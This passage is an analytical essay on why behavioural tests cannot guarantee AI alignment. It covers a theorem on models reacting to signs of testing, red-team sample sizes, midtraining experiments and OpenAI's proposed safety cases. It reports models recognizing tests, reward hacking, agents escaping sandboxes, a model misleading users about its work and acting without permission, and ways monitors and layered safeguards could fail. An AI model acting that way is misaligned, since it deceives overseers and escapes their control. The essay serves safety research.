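Arvan's own remedy has the same difficulty. He thinks we can control AI systems only the way we control people, through police, military and social practices that reward good behavior and deter bad behavior. But a system that has responded to incentives so far might stop responding once it is powerful enough to ignore them.

### Why engineers trust bridges

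Suppose a bridge has carried 40 tonnes in each of 100 load tests. The results fit both the rule that it always carries 40 tonnes and the rule that it carries 40 tonnes until next January and then collapses. Nobody closes a bridge because the second rule also fits. If Arvan's reasoning were enough to rule out confidence in language models, it would rule out confidence in bridges too.

Engineers have better evidence about bridges than the load tests alone, and most of it is missing for language models:

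- They know what holds a bridge up. They can measure the strength of the steel on samples and calculate the stress in each beam. A collapse next January would need a cause, such as corrosion or a growing crack, and inspectors know where to look for one. Nobody can yet make the equivalent calculation from a language model's weights.
- One load test covers many loads, because a bridge that carries 40 tonnes will almost certainly carry 30. Prompts have no such order. Even in Go, a program that had learned to defend against one ring of stones lost to a slightly larger ring.
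- Engineers build bridges to carry much more than the expected load, which covers some of their errors. Developers have no comparable measure of how much alignment a model has to spare.
- A bridge cannot react to being tested. A language model receives the test as text, and the text may differ recognizably from what ordinary users write.

CoinRun showed that training also produces, in practice, unintended rules that fit the training data, so this possibility is more serious for a trained network than for a steel beam.

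These are differences in the strength of the evidence, and even the evidence for bridges does not guarantee that they are safe. The Tacoma Narrows Bridge in Washington State collapsed in 1940, four months after it opened, in a wind of about 40 miles per hour. Its designers had allowed for the steady pressure of wind but not for the way wind can twist a flexible deck. Arvan's argument correctly rules out a guarantee from tests alone, for both bridges and language models. How much confidence a model deserves depends on how much evidence we have of the kinds engineers have for bridges.

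### A theorem about recognizable tests

Santos-Grueiro (2026), in *On the Limits of Behavioral Alignment*, formalizes the worry that a model might react to being tested. He treats an evaluation as a fixed procedure that can produce only a finite set of conversations. A hypothesis about the model's alignment specifies how the model would behave in every possible conversation, tested or not. The model's replies may depend on the conversation so far and on a *signal*, which is anything the model receives that correlates with being tested, such as the standard formatting of test prompts. The model can respond to this signal without understanding that it is being tested.

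The theorem has three assumptions:

1. The evaluator sees behavior only in the finite set of test conversations.
2. The possible hypotheses include some under which behavior depends on the signal.
3. At least two hypotheses predict the same behavior in all the test conversations and different behavior elsewhere.

Santos-Grueiro concludes that no behavioral test of this kind can tell those two hypotheses apart. To prove this, he writes the probability of a test conversation as the product, over all turns, of the probability of each evaluator message and the probability of each model reply. He then averages over the possible signals. Both hypotheses give each reply the same probability, so they also give the same probability to every transcript and to every score the evaluator might compute from the transcripts. Passing the tests therefore shows only that the model's policy belongs to a class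 of policies that behave the same way under test.

The proof is short because the third assumption contains most of the conclusion. The second assumption makes the third plausible for current models, which are flexible enough to react to small cues. The theorem is still useful because it shows that more testing of the same kind does not help. The certificates in the previous section improve with more clean trials, but those trials must be drawn from the conditions of use, and tests that the model can recognize are not.

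Santos-Grueiro illustrates this with a simulated agent that crosses a bridge over lava on a 10 × 10 grid. The bridge has visible guardrails in all 1,000 test layouts, but only half the bridges have them in deployment, a difference the testers did not model. One policy always avoids the lava. Another avoids it where there are plenty of guardrails and otherwise takes a risky shortcut to save steps. Over 100,000 test episodes, the first policy failed 0.009% of the time and the second 0.008%. In deployment conditions, the first failed 0.024% of the time and the second 48.381%.

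He also proves that the probability of any action can differ between testing and use by at most √(2I), where I is the information that the model's input carries about which of the two it is in. If the input carries no such information, the model behaves the same way in both. If I is 0.005 nats, which is less than 1% of one bit, the limit is 10 percentage points. To bring the limit below one in a million, I must be below 5 × 10^−13 nats. Evaluators can lower I by testing on randomly chosen real requests and adding nothing that marks them as tests.

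Santos-Grueiro says that his theorem is not a universal impossibility result. Tests might identify the right policy if the class of possible policies were much more restricted, for example to those too simple to represent context. He does not claim that behavioral testing is useless, that benchmarks are flawed by design, or that a model that behaves well is deceptive. Benchmarks are valid measures of performance on the conversations they cover, but he thinks it is a mistake to extend their results to everything the model might do.

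One objection is that training prefers simple rules, and a rule that depends on signs of a test is more complicated than one that does not. Santos-Grueiro responds by demonstrating that a current open language model can behave differently when it sees signs of an evaluation. This shows that ordinary training methods can produce such a policy, but not how often they would produce one that nobody intended, which is what the objection is about.

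### Evidence from inside the network

Santos-Grueiro proposes observing more than behavior. For example, evaluators could also record a model's internal activations, the numbers its artificial neurons compute while producing an answer. Two policies that give the same answers in every test may have different activations, in which case the theorem no longer applies. In the lava example, an evaluator who saw that the agent counts guardrails before choosing a path would know to test the agent without guardrails.

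A model's internal structure can matter even if evaluators have tested every input. For example, a network with two weights, a and b, could output a × b × x, where x is the input. One such network has a = 1 and b = 1, and another has a = 10 and b = 0.1. Both return their input unchanged, so no test of their outputs can distinguish them. If each is then trained for one step on an example with an input of 1 and a correct output of 0, gradient descent, the standard method, changes each weight in proportion to the other. With a step size of 0.1 and half the squared error as the loss, the first network's weights become 0.9 and 0.9, and its output for an input of 1 falls to 0.81. The second network's weights become 9.99 and −0.9, and its output for the same input becomes −8.99. Developers who update a model after testing it could predict this difference only by looking at the weights.

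Arvan also rejects evidence from a network's internals. He argues that researchers observe those internals in only a tiny share of situations, so they face the same problem. He is right if the aim is a guarantee, since predicting activations on untested prompts from those on tested ones is still induction. But engineers also reason inductively about bridges, and their knowledge of a bridge's structure is still better evidence than more load tests.

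Such knowledge is still weak for neural networks. Santos-Grueiro does not claim that current tools are good enough for robust guarantees. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young (2026), in *Questionnaire Responses Do Not Capture the Safety of AI Agents*, judge that researchers do not yet understand the internals of models well enough to base rigorous safety evaluations on them. Practically all useful assessments are currently behavioral, so it matters what a behavioral test can establish.

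### Three conditions for a safety evaluation

*Red teaming* means trying to provoke harmful behavior in order to find weaknesses. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, sets out three conditions that an evaluation must meet before its results support a claim about behavior in use:

- *Statistical sufficiency*: the sample is large enough to distinguish a real difference from chance.
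- *Distributional validity*: the test prompts represent what the model will receive in use.
- *Structural generalization*: the model's good behavior extends beyond the particular prompts in the test.

For the first condition, Kaur compares two hypotheses, that a model gives harmful answers at some rate p and that the rate is p/2. Each harmless answer multiplies the odds on the higher rate by (1 − p)/(1 − p/2). The widely used AdvBench test has 520 prompts. If a model answers all of them harmlessly, the odds fall by a factor of about 14 when p = 1%. When p = 0.1%, they fall only to 0.77 times their earlier value, which is hardly any evidence. The table gives the number of independent prompts, all with harmless answers, needed to cut the odds by a given factor.

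| Reduction in the odds on the higher rate | p = 1% | p = 0.1% | p = 0.01% | p = 0.001% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 times | 138 | 1,386 | 13,862 | 138,629 |
| 10 times | 458 | 4,602 | 46,049 | 460,514 |
| 100 times | 915 | 9,204 | 92,097 | 921,028 |

Kaur compares these requirements with eight widely used test suites, which have between 250 and 2,100 prompts. Most are large enough for harms that occur at a rate of around 1%, but the suites are too small for rarer harms, by several orders of magnitude for the rarest. The comparison uses only suite sizes and assumed harm rates, and Kaur acknowledges that published estimates of the real rates are sparse. The suites also measure different things, and one tests whether a model wrongly refuses safe requests.

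A clean result can be stronger evidence than a failure. Suppose we test a model on 520 prompts to judge whether it gives harmful answers to 1% of prompts or to half that. At 1% we expect about five harmful answers, so seeing only one favors the lower rate, and seeing none favors it more strongly. If the two rates are instead one in 10,000 and half that, a clean result lowers the odds of the higher rate by less than 3%, while one harmful answer nearly doubles them.

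These calculations assume independent prompts, but test writers often produce many variations on one template. If the prompts come in families of 25 and the answers within a family have a correlation of 0.1, 520 prompts carry about as much information as 153 independent ones.

When an expert adapts each attempt to the model's last reply, the whole campaign counts as one trial, however many messages it takes. It can still provide more evidence than hundreds of fixed prompts. If it would succeed against 90% of unsafe models and 10% of safe ones, a single failed campaign cuts the odds that the model is unsafe by a factor of nine. If it would succeed against 85% of safe models instead of 10%, the factor is only 1.5. To estimate the success rate against unsafe models, evaluators have to try the campaign on a model they know to be capable of the harm. Kaur finds that laboratories often build such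 models but almost never report the rate.

The evidence on the second condition is less favorable. Kaur compared the prompts in two common tests, AdvBench and HarmBench, with 9,089 real user queries. By two measures of text similarity, the test prompts were more than three times as similar to one another as to the real queries. But the queries represent ordinary use, while the tests imitate attacks, so the test prompts may be much closer to what real attackers send. Kaur knows of no large public collection of real attacks that could be used to check this. As with the drone's courses, a clean test result supports a limit on the harm to expect in use only if some assumption links the tests to use.

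Many evaluations also ask a model what it would do rather than observe what it does. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young describe a typical question in which a model learns from an email that its developers will replace it tomorrow, and must say whether it would secretly copy itself. An *agent*, a language model with software that lets it take actions, would never receive that question in real use. It might receive chat messages about lunch, a fire safety policy, and an email that mentions a new version, and it would have to notice that the email concerned it. It could also act through tools, whereas the questionnaire usually offers a few fixed answers. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young conclude that a model's answers are unlikely to represent how the agent behaves, though they call their evidence preliminary.

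Kaur measures the third condition least directly. Other researchers have got past models' refusals by rewriting harmful requests in the past tense, in another language, in a code or as role-play. A model that refuses the original request but answers the rewritten one has learned about the wording rather than the harm. Kaur recommends that developers report results on reworded prompts and on types of attack not included in training.

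Public reports often leave out basic figures. In a preliminary review of nine disclosures about leading models, Kaur found only one result that included the exact numbers of both harmful outcomes and trials. None of the disclosures gave the information needed to correct for related prompts.

### Two motives behind the same choices

A model meets the third condition only if training has taught it something more general than the examples. Several experiments published in 2026 tested when that happens. One method developers hope will help is *alignment midtraining*. After a model has learned to predict text, but before it learns to act as an assistant, they train it on many documents that describe the principles it should follow. If later training examples fit several motives, the model should then adopt the one in the documents. Midtraining is thus meant to give the model a better inductive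 bias.

Baines, Bostock and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-Testing Alignment Midtraining*, tested this in an invented shipping trade, where the model assigns trading runs to crews. One set of documents described dispatchers who follow a charter, with rules about qualifications and fair turns that never mention cost, and another described dispatchers who maximize profit by choosing the cheapest crew. The researchers trained copies of GLM-4.5-Air, a model with about 110 billion weights, on 190 million tokens (word fragments) of one kind of document or the other. Each copy then learned the task from 8,192 examples in which both motives lead to the same choice. Finally, the researchers tested each copy on cases in which the motives conflict.

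Midtraining worked well here. The model trained on charter documents made the charter's choice in 90% of the conflicting cases, and the model trained on profit documents made the profitable choice in 92%. The examples fit more than one motive, as the CoinRun levels had, and the documents determined which one each model acted on.

The researchers then replaced 164 of the 8,192 examples, or 2%, with cases that clearly favored the opposite motive. The charter model now made the charter's choice only 13% of the time, and the profit model made the profitable choice 46% of the time. As in CoinRun, 2% of the examples made a large difference, but here the new examples were wrong and undid most of the effect of the charter documents.

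The charter model given the 164 profit examples showed as much knowledge of the charter as the one without them, and endorsed it about as often. An evaluator who only asked the two models about their principles would have missed the change, which is the failure Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young expect of questionnaires.

The documents also did not reliably teach rules that the later examples never demonstrated. In another experiment, the examples showed the model following five of the charter's seven clauses. It learned those five fully, with or without charter documents. On the other two, the documents raised compliance from 19% to 53% in GLM-4.5-Air and from 26% to 37% in a smaller model, Gemma 3 27B. The gains were smaller when the documents only described the two clauses, without worked examples. In a separate test with an invented version of Python, compliance with undemonstrated rules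 fell during the later training.

The charter documents raised the share of charter choices by 34 percentage points under supervised training, but by 8 under reinforcement learning with no written reasoning before the answer. When the model did reason in writing, it sometimes quoted the charter and then made the profitable choice.

Baines and colleagues ran most conditions only once, in simple invented settings. They expect the leading developers to have better methods, but published results from those developers are mixed. According to Baines and colleagues, researchers at Anthropic found that documents about a model's principles improved its behavior in new situations, and that the effect could survive reinforcement learning. Researchers at OpenAI found that such effects tend to disappear when a model later learns to reason.

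### The same safety examples in a different order

Wrong data is a realistic problem in safety training. In *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment*, Kumar, Smith and Yadav (2026) checked two popular collections of safety training data, in which each entry pairs a preferred answer with a rejected one. In one collection, 82.2% of the preferred answers were unsafe, because the label meant only that an answer was the safer of the two. In the other, 87.2% of the rejected answers were safe, because people had rejected them for being unhelpful. The researchers had another language model judge every answer, and kept only the pairs with a safe preferred answer and an unsafe rejected one.

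They then trained three open models, each with 8 to 9 billion weights and no built-in safety behavior, to prefer the safe answers. The standard method presents the pairs in random order. Kumar and colleagues sorted them from easy to hard, counting a pair as easy if the model's answer before training was closer to the safe one. They also split training into three stages. In each stage after the first, they measured the model's changes against the result of the previous stage instead of the original model.

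Their method lowered the rate of harmful answers by 13.6 percentage points, averaged over the three models, on safety tests that differed from the training data. It also lowered the success rate of five kinds of *jailbreak* (an attack that gets a model to answer requests it should refuse) by 16.5 points. The models still almost never refused harmless requests. Models trained with the new method on 75% of the training pairs were as safe as models trained with the standard method on all of them.

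This is a clear case of safety training generalizing better without wider coverage. Both methods used the same examples, but the order and stages of training changed what the models learned. The results do not show how well the method would work against an attacker who adapts to it, because the models were small and the results are averages over known tests and attacks.

### Training one trait and changing another

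If researchers could predict how training generalizes, they would depend less on testing every condition. In *Predicting how model propensities generalize out of distribution*, Hunter, Terry and colleagues (2026) tried to predict this for 24 traits, including cooperation, power-seeking, flattery and willingness to help with harmful requests. They strengthened one trait at a time in three language models and measured how the others changed. The four methods were an instruction, eight examples in the prompt, further training on 50 examples, and reinforcement learning. Another language model scored the answers.

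In the 237 runs that shifted the intended trait, the other traits shifted by about a quarter as much on average. Some of these side effects were worrying. Training for cooperation made all three models more willing to help with harmful requests, by 0.84 standard deviations on average. Training a model to claim to be sentient raised its tendency toward self-preservation by 1.10 standard deviations.

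The researchers then compared ways of predicting the side effects of training on examples. The table gives the rank correlation between each prediction and the measured effects.

| Basis of the forecast | Correlation |
|---|---|
| The same training on the other models | 0.71 |
| The average side effect of training the same model on other traits | 0.58 |
| Instructing the same model to show the trait | 0.58 |
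| Judgment of Claude Opus 5.5, a much stronger model | about 0.35 |
| Correlations between similar traits in people | 0.32 |
| The model's own prediction | 0.24 |
| The reverse experiment, training the second trait and measuring the first | 0.18 |

The better forecasts all came from running a similar experiment, while forecasts from reasoning about the traits were much worse. The second row has a simple explanation for one of the models, Qwen3.5-9B. Whatever trait the researchers trained, the model tended to move back toward its base version, from before it was trained as an assistant. As it did, it refused fewer harmful requests and showed less care for the user.

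Hunter and colleagues ran each combination only once. Some of their traits inherently overlap, so part of what they measured is not generalization to anything new. Their examples may also have taught several traits at once. They still recommend that developers repeat safety evaluations after any further training, because even training for a harmless trait can weaken a model's safety behavior.

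## Safety cases for frontier AI training

A developer that repeats its evaluations after every round of training still has to explain why the results justify the next step. One way to do this is with a safety case, which engineers already use in aviation and nuclear power. Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026) note in *Clear, Compelling Arguments* that the debate about safety cases for frontier AI models, the most capable ones of their time, is still young. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) applies the idea to development as well as release, so a company would have to explain why a system is safe enough to train.

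### How a safety case fits together

A safety case for the box-pushing arm might have these parts:

- *Claim*: over the next year, the arm will fail in at most 0.5% of its pushes.
- *Setting*: one warehouse, with a level table and boxes of 1 to 3 kilograms.
- *Evidence*: 1,000 trials without a failure, on boxes that testers picked at random from the shelves. By the 3/n rule, the failure rate on such boxes is at most 0.3%.
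- *Argument*: at most 0.2% of next year's boxes will differ from this year's in a way that matters. Even if the arm fails on all of those, its overall failure rate is at most 0.5%.

The trials support the 0.3% but not the 0.2%, which is about boxes that have not arrived yet. The warehouse could get the 0.2% figure from its suppliers. It could also install a scale that rejects any box above 3 kilograms, so that the safety case depends on the scale instead of the suppliers. The scale would still let through a 2.5-kilogram box that leaks.

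### OpenAI's proposal

On September 28, 2026, OpenAI published *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, which proposed requiring developers to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. In such a run, a language model attempts many tasks, often as an agent using software tools, and automated graders score the attempts. OpenAI called full safety cases an "aspirational north star". It doubted that they could soon be as rigorous as those for aviation or nuclear power, because each new level of capability brings new complexity. A more capable model is therefore a new condition, even if its surroundings stay the same.

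The documentation would cover alignment training, containment and monitoring, and each of these depends on a different assumption about new conditions.

**Alignment training** should make the model less inclined to misbehave. One common problem is *reward hacking*, in which a model earns a high score in a way its developers did not intend. According to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*, OpenAI recommends that AI agents and people check the training data for flaws, and that graders penalize attempts to exploit the tests. Developers should also track whether the model recognizes that it is being tested, and set thresholds that block a run. Graders should not see the model's written reasoning, because a model rewarded for how its reasoning looks may learn to write reasoning that hides its aims.

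This argument assumes a model that behaves well on the checked tasks will also behave well on tasks it has not met. Checking the tasks is worthwhile, since a 2% share of wrong examples undid most of the charter documents' effect in Baines and colleagues' experiments. But even tasks without errors can fit several rules, as the CoinRun levels did.

**Containment** limits what a misbehaving model can reach by running it in a *sandbox*, a closed-off computing environment. OpenAI recommends using saved versions of the model from the same training run to attack the sandbox, the machines that host it and every service the model could touch. This assumes that no later version will find a route that these attacks missed. Go programs that withstood every known attacker later lost to a newly trained one, which gives reason to doubt that assumption.

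**Monitoring** should catch misbehavior while it is happening. *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, a summary by 卜淑情 for the Chinese news site Wallstreetcn, describes a monitor with high *recall* on known types of misbehavior, meaning that it flags nearly every instance. If nobody acknowledges a priority alert within a set time, the training run pauses automatically. Engineers can estimate recall by replaying past incidents. If a monitor misses none of the replays, the 3/n rule gives an upper bound on how often it misses that kind of failure. Engineers have nothing to replay for a kind of failure that has never happened, so they must assume that it will resemble past failures closely enough to trigger the same alerts.

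Safety cases also depend on dangerous behavior unfolding slowly enough for somebody to react. Under rules OpenAI adopted in August, the company aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes of a concern coming up, and its teams should pause the activity if they cannot rule out a real violation within another 30 minutes, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026). By November, OpenAI had also built a system that stops a model's output within 35 seconds of a stop command, according to IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*. Deciding to stop could still take most of an hour.

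OpenAI also proposed that a colleague look for flaws in the safety case and write a dissent, which the training team must answer. The senior leaders who review the case, including the head of safety and the chief scientist, could each veto the run. If somebody finds a problem that undermines the case, such as a new security vulnerability, the company should pause all affected runs. These rules make it more likely that somebody thinks of a factor everyone else has missed.

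In *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz thinks that carrying out the whole list would greatly improve on current practice but would not be a safety case for a sufficiently advanced AI. He is uneasy about relying on a list of risks, which is complete only if its writers have thought of every risk. He also wants developers to count an attempt at misbehavior as an incident even when a safeguard blocks it or the model abandons it. That would give them more data, because attempts should be more common than successes.

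### What the layers share

OpenAI says it layers its safeguards so that if one fails, another can still prevent or limit the harm. Suppose three such layers each fail in 1 dangerous situation in 100. If they fail independently, all three fail in 1 dangerous situation in a million.

Suppose that in 1 in 1,000 dangerous situations, the model has gained an ability that defeats all three layers. It recognizes the tests, finds a gap in the sandbox and leaves its plans out of its written reasoning. The combined failure rate is then at least 1 in 1,000, however well the layers work otherwise. The three voting programs that Butler and Finelli analyzed have the same weakness.

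Rising capability could plausibly cause several safety layers to fail together. According to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026), OpenAI has found that models become harder to monitor as they become more capable. A safety case that multiplies the failure rates of its layers therefore needs evidence that they fail independently, which tests of each layer alone do not provide.

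### Two escapes and a withheld model

In July 2026, agents in one of OpenAI's cybersecurity evaluations broke out of an environment that was meant to be isolated. Campus Technology's *OpenAI Pumps Brakes on Frontier AI Training After Hugging Face Breach* (2026) reports that the breach reached the production systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data sets. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), published in November, concludes that the company should not rely on sandboxing alone to contain highly capable models.

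OpenAI had already described a smaller failure of the same kind in *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026). Its earlier models stopped when they ran into the limits of their sandbox. A new model, trained to work on one task for very long periods, kept trying, and in one case it took about an hour to get past a barrier that had held for the earlier models. The barrier's record was good evidence about models that give up quickly, but nobody had varied persistence, and the company's existing evaluations did not reveal the problem.

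After containment failed in July, OpenAI strengthened the isolation of its research systems. On September 20, a model in training got around that isolation through a misconfigured network service and gained limited access to the internet. IT之家 reports that OpenAI then stopped training and evaluating its most capable models for 11 days. The safeguards as a whole worked better than in July, because the access was limited and OpenAI stopped, but containment failed again through a route that the repairs had not closed.

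Testing worked better that month, when OpenAI withheld a finished model, GPT-6.1 Astra, after it did worse than its predecessor on internal tests. Mowshowitz quotes a *Wall Street Journal* interview with Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, who said that the model was not always honest with users about what it had and had not done. The model also went ahead with tasks without asking permission, and at times turned to outside tools even when that might be unsafe.

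Failures in tests are easier to interpret than successes. OpenAI could conclude that GPT-6.1 Astra sometimes misleads users without assuming anything about new conditions, because the model had already done so in tests. If the model had passed, OpenAI would have had to assume that it would behave the same way in new conditions to conclude that it would be honest in use.

The company hopes to train later models from the same base, which again raises the problem of choosing a policy by its test scores. If a model passes after many others have failed, evaluators should run a new set of tests on it.

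### Two barrels

Writers on AI alignment sometimes explain the limits of testing with two barrels. If somebody draws n balls at random from barrel A and all are white, the 3/n rule bounds the share of other colors in A, but not in barrel B. The draws may still tell us something about B if the barrels are alike, so it matters whether there are specific reasons to think they differ.

We usually have no specific reason to think that a pattern seen under one set of conditions will break under another. For example, Hume's general doubt about induction is the only reason to suspect that the mass of an electron might change after some date. For an advanced AI, however, there are two specific reasons to suspect that it will behave differently once it is powerful than it did while it was weak and under supervision.

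An AI has more options as it becomes more powerful. Suppose its goal is to make people smile. While it is weak, the best way may be to make them happy. Later it might be able to produce smiles in ways nobody would want, such as with drugs. Its goal would not have changed, much as the CoinRun agent kept heading for the end of the level after the coin had moved.

A system that can plan may also behave well because it is being watched. Suppose a company hires a bookkeeper and has him handle petty cash for 100 days. A thief who steals on half of all days would almost certainly give himself away. A patient thief, who is waiting for access to the main accounts, might take petty cash on only 1 day in 100. He would have about a 37% chance of stealing nothing in the 100 days, so a clean record cuts the odds that the bookkeeper is a patient thief by a factor of only 2.7. If a patient thief would never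 take petty cash, the clean record is no evidence about whether the bookkeeper is one.

Good behavior while the stakes are low is weak evidence that an AI does not resemble the patient thief, so the evidence has to come from elsewhere, such as records of the model's reasoning. This does not mean that an AI is likely to resemble the thief.

### Dangerous inputs

Developers can test a model in some of the new conditions as well, but they cannot give it the means to do enormous harm just to see whether it uses them. By the 3/n rule, showing that a model causes a catastrophe in fewer than 1% of the situations that allow one would take about 300 such situations without a catastrophe. If the rate were in fact 1%, the trials themselves would very probably cause at least one.

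Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher, calls this problem "generalization without room for mistakes" in the sixth essay of his series *How do we solve the alignment problem?* He calls situations in which an AI could successfully go rogue *dangerous inputs*. Developers have to train and test on safe inputs and rely on good behavior carrying over to dangerous ones, and after a full loss of control they cannot try again. Five further difficulties make this worse:

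- Developers may be unable to judge whether behavior is good even on safe inputs, for instance when the actions are very complicated.
- They may see bad behavior and still be unable to train it away, as with jailbreaks.
- Some safe inputs are unavailable. Nobody can yet observe how a model would act if it were much more intelligent.
- The AI may actively work against the tests.
- People understand little of what happens inside the model.

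Carlsmith adds that safe inputs become rarer as models become more capable. A model that is good enough at hacking is dangerous to run on most computer systems. The July evaluation is an example, although it fell far short of the catastrophes he has in mind. OpenAI had treated the evaluation as a safe input, but its safety depended on the sandbox.

Developers can try to get around the problem with mock dangers, in which a model seems to have a harmful option that does not exist. Santos-Grueiro's bound implies that this works to the extent that the model cannot tell the mock danger from a real one. Convincingly mocking control over a single server seems feasible, but a mock of power over a whole country would have to withstand inspection by a system that may be better than its designers at spotting inconsistencies.

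### Why the leap may be manageable

Carlsmith does not think the problem is hopeless. He is confident that his best friend Bob would not kill him if given the chance, although Bob has never had one. He also notes that engineers landed people on the moon on the first attempt, and that an AI only has to be safe on the dangerous inputs it will actually meet.

Our confidence in these examples comes from background knowledge that we don't have for a new kind of AI. We know a great deal about how friends behave, from centuries of records and from being human ourselves. Before the first moon landing, astronauts had orbited the moon and taken a landing craft to within about 15 kilometers of its surface, and the physics of the last stretch was well known. The moon also could not react to being tested, whereas an AI might.

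The point about actual inputs is stronger because developers can influence which inputs a model receives. Containment keeps an AI in the setting that its safety case describes, as the scale does for the arm.

Carlsmith mainly proposes studying how behavior carries over from one set of safe inputs to another. Developers can quickly run a model on huge numbers of prompts, changing one detail at a time to find out which details cause bad behavior, which is rarely possible with people. Developers could also train a model on some kinds of safe input and check whether its good behavior extends to kinds they left out. Hunter and colleagues' best forecasts came from running a similar experiment on another model, which supports this approach, although even those forecasts were far from certain.

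The approach works much better if the AI is not faking its good behavior, so Carlsmith's plan depends on preventing this. He thinks the available methods for doing so could easily fail, and he doubts that his outline deserves to be called a plan. He also notes that a model that cheats on its tasks because of flawed training would not necessarily try to take over the world, and he treats the link between the two as an open question.

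*How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?* compares AI systems with image classifiers, which make mistakes no human would, especially on images altered to fool them, yet can be reliable enough for practical use outside their training distribution. The comparison's usefulness depends on the new condition. ResNet-50 lost far more accuracy on pixelated images than on images with altered brightness, and an overall judgment that classifiers are "reliable enough" would not have predicted which change would do more harm. Images altered to fool classifiers are the more worrying precedent, because an AI trying to evade its restrictions, or a person trying to misuse it, would also be searching for cases where those restrictions fail.

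### Taking smaller steps

On Carlsmith's account, each increase in capability creates a new set of dangerous inputs, and so a new first attempt. He adds that success at one step is some evidence about the next, and that a safe model could help with the work. This is a reason to take small steps. In August, OpenAI kept its largest planned training run on hold while it used smaller runs to study the model's behavior and test its safeguards. Using the small runs to predict the large one assumes that behavior changes gradually with scale. OpenAI itself has remarked that each level brings new complexity, which is a reason to check that assumption at every step.

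Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's chief executive and president, have since proposed making such checks a common standard. InfoCom reports that developers would have to demonstrate adequate safeguards whenever a model is about to cross a set capability threshold. For the first threshold, the criteria would focus on whether people can still monitor the model.

The thresholds would rest mainly on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts the next part of a text. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, acknowledges that perplexity is hard to compare between laboratories and does not capture gains from step-by-step reasoning. A model could therefore become much more capable without crossing a threshold that would trigger testing.

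### Proof against a model of the world

A mathematical proof can cover conditions that nobody can safely sample. In 2024 David Dalrymple and colleagues proposed an approach called "guaranteed safe" AI, which has three parts. A *world model* describes mathematically how the AI's actions affect its surroundings. A *safety specification* states which effects are acceptable. A *verifier* then produces a checkable proof that the AI meets the specification in every situation the world model allows, or a bound on the probability that it does not.

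For the arm, the world model might include every level table and every box of 1 to 3 kilograms with a friction coefficient between 0.2 and 0.6. The heaviest box with the highest friction needs a push of 17.6 newtons, so a controller that raises its force steadily to 18 newtons until the box starts to slide will move every box in the model. This is certain without any trials, and it is a stronger result than any number of successful pushes could give because it covers infinitely many boxes.

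The 5-kilogram box is outside the model, so the proof does not apply to it. The engineers can widen the model to boxes of up to 10 kilograms, and the arm then needs nearly 59 newtons. They can let the mass change during a push, which covers leaks, and let the friction change too, which covers wet tables. But if they allow every possible box, they also allow one glued to the table, which no controller can move. To prove anything, the engineers have to exclude some conditions, and they can learn which ones are safe to exclude only by observing real warehouses.

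This is the basis of the main criticism of the proposal. A proof applies only to the world model, and critics doubt that anyone can write a sufficiently accurate model of a human body or a society, where an advanced AI could do harm in ways its designers had not described. Defenders can reply that a proof makes its assumptions explicit, so that other people can examine them, and that some settings are simple enough to model well, with computer code the best example. Even there, a proof that a sandbox program has no exit could be correct and still miss an escape like the one in September if the model left out the settings of the network around the sandbox.

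Proofs seem most useful when a claim depends on few features of the world. For example, if a robot arm's motor cannot produce more than 18 newtons, the arm cannot push a box harder than that, whatever the box contains.

### The wording of safety claims

A safety claim can go well beyond its evidence. OpenAI's July account of its long-running model mostly avoids this. The company rebuilt its monitoring and replayed a small set of situations in which the model had misbehaved. The new safeguards caught considerably more of the misbehavior, and the company judged everything they missed to be of low severity. After several weeks of renewed internal use, it wrote that it had not observed any serious circumvention of the safeguards. This claim covers what OpenAI saw, so it is only as strong as the monitoring behind it. The replays cannot show how well the monitor would catch kinds of misbehavior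 that were not in the set. OpenAI accepted this limit in the same document, writing that "no fixed evaluation suite can anticipate every behavior".

In its looser November account, OpenAI wrote that its new requirements, including safety cases, give it greater confidence to move forward safely. Greater confidence is reasonable after more checks, but the statement does not specify which failures those checks would have caught.

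Outside assessors have worded their claims more precisely. In November, OpenAI signed agreements with four organizations, including Apollo Research, which studies deception by AI systems. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz reports that a team of six from Apollo will spend four months inside the company assessing four claims about *subversion*, in which a model covertly works against its developers' intentions. The table lists what each claim would need.

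| Claim | Evidence that bears on it directly | Assumption needed to extend it to new conditions |
|---|---|---|
| Training did not incentivize subversion | Training data, graders and records of changes | Reviewers can recognize every incentive, including accidental ones |
| Strong evaluations and red teaming do not elicit subversion | Test results | The tests would succeed against a model that was capable of subversion |
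| Models have not attempted subversion during internal use | Logs of that use | The monitors would have noticed, and later use will be similar |
| Reasoning behind subversion would be detectable | Trials on models that researchers have trained to subvert | Subversion that arises by itself leaves similar traces |

None of the four is a claim that the model is safe. The first three concern what has already happened, so the assessors could in principle settle them by examining records and running tests. The fourth, about detectability, is a prediction. It matters most to the safety case because the monitoring layer depends on it, but the assessors can test it only on subversion they have produced themselves or already caught.
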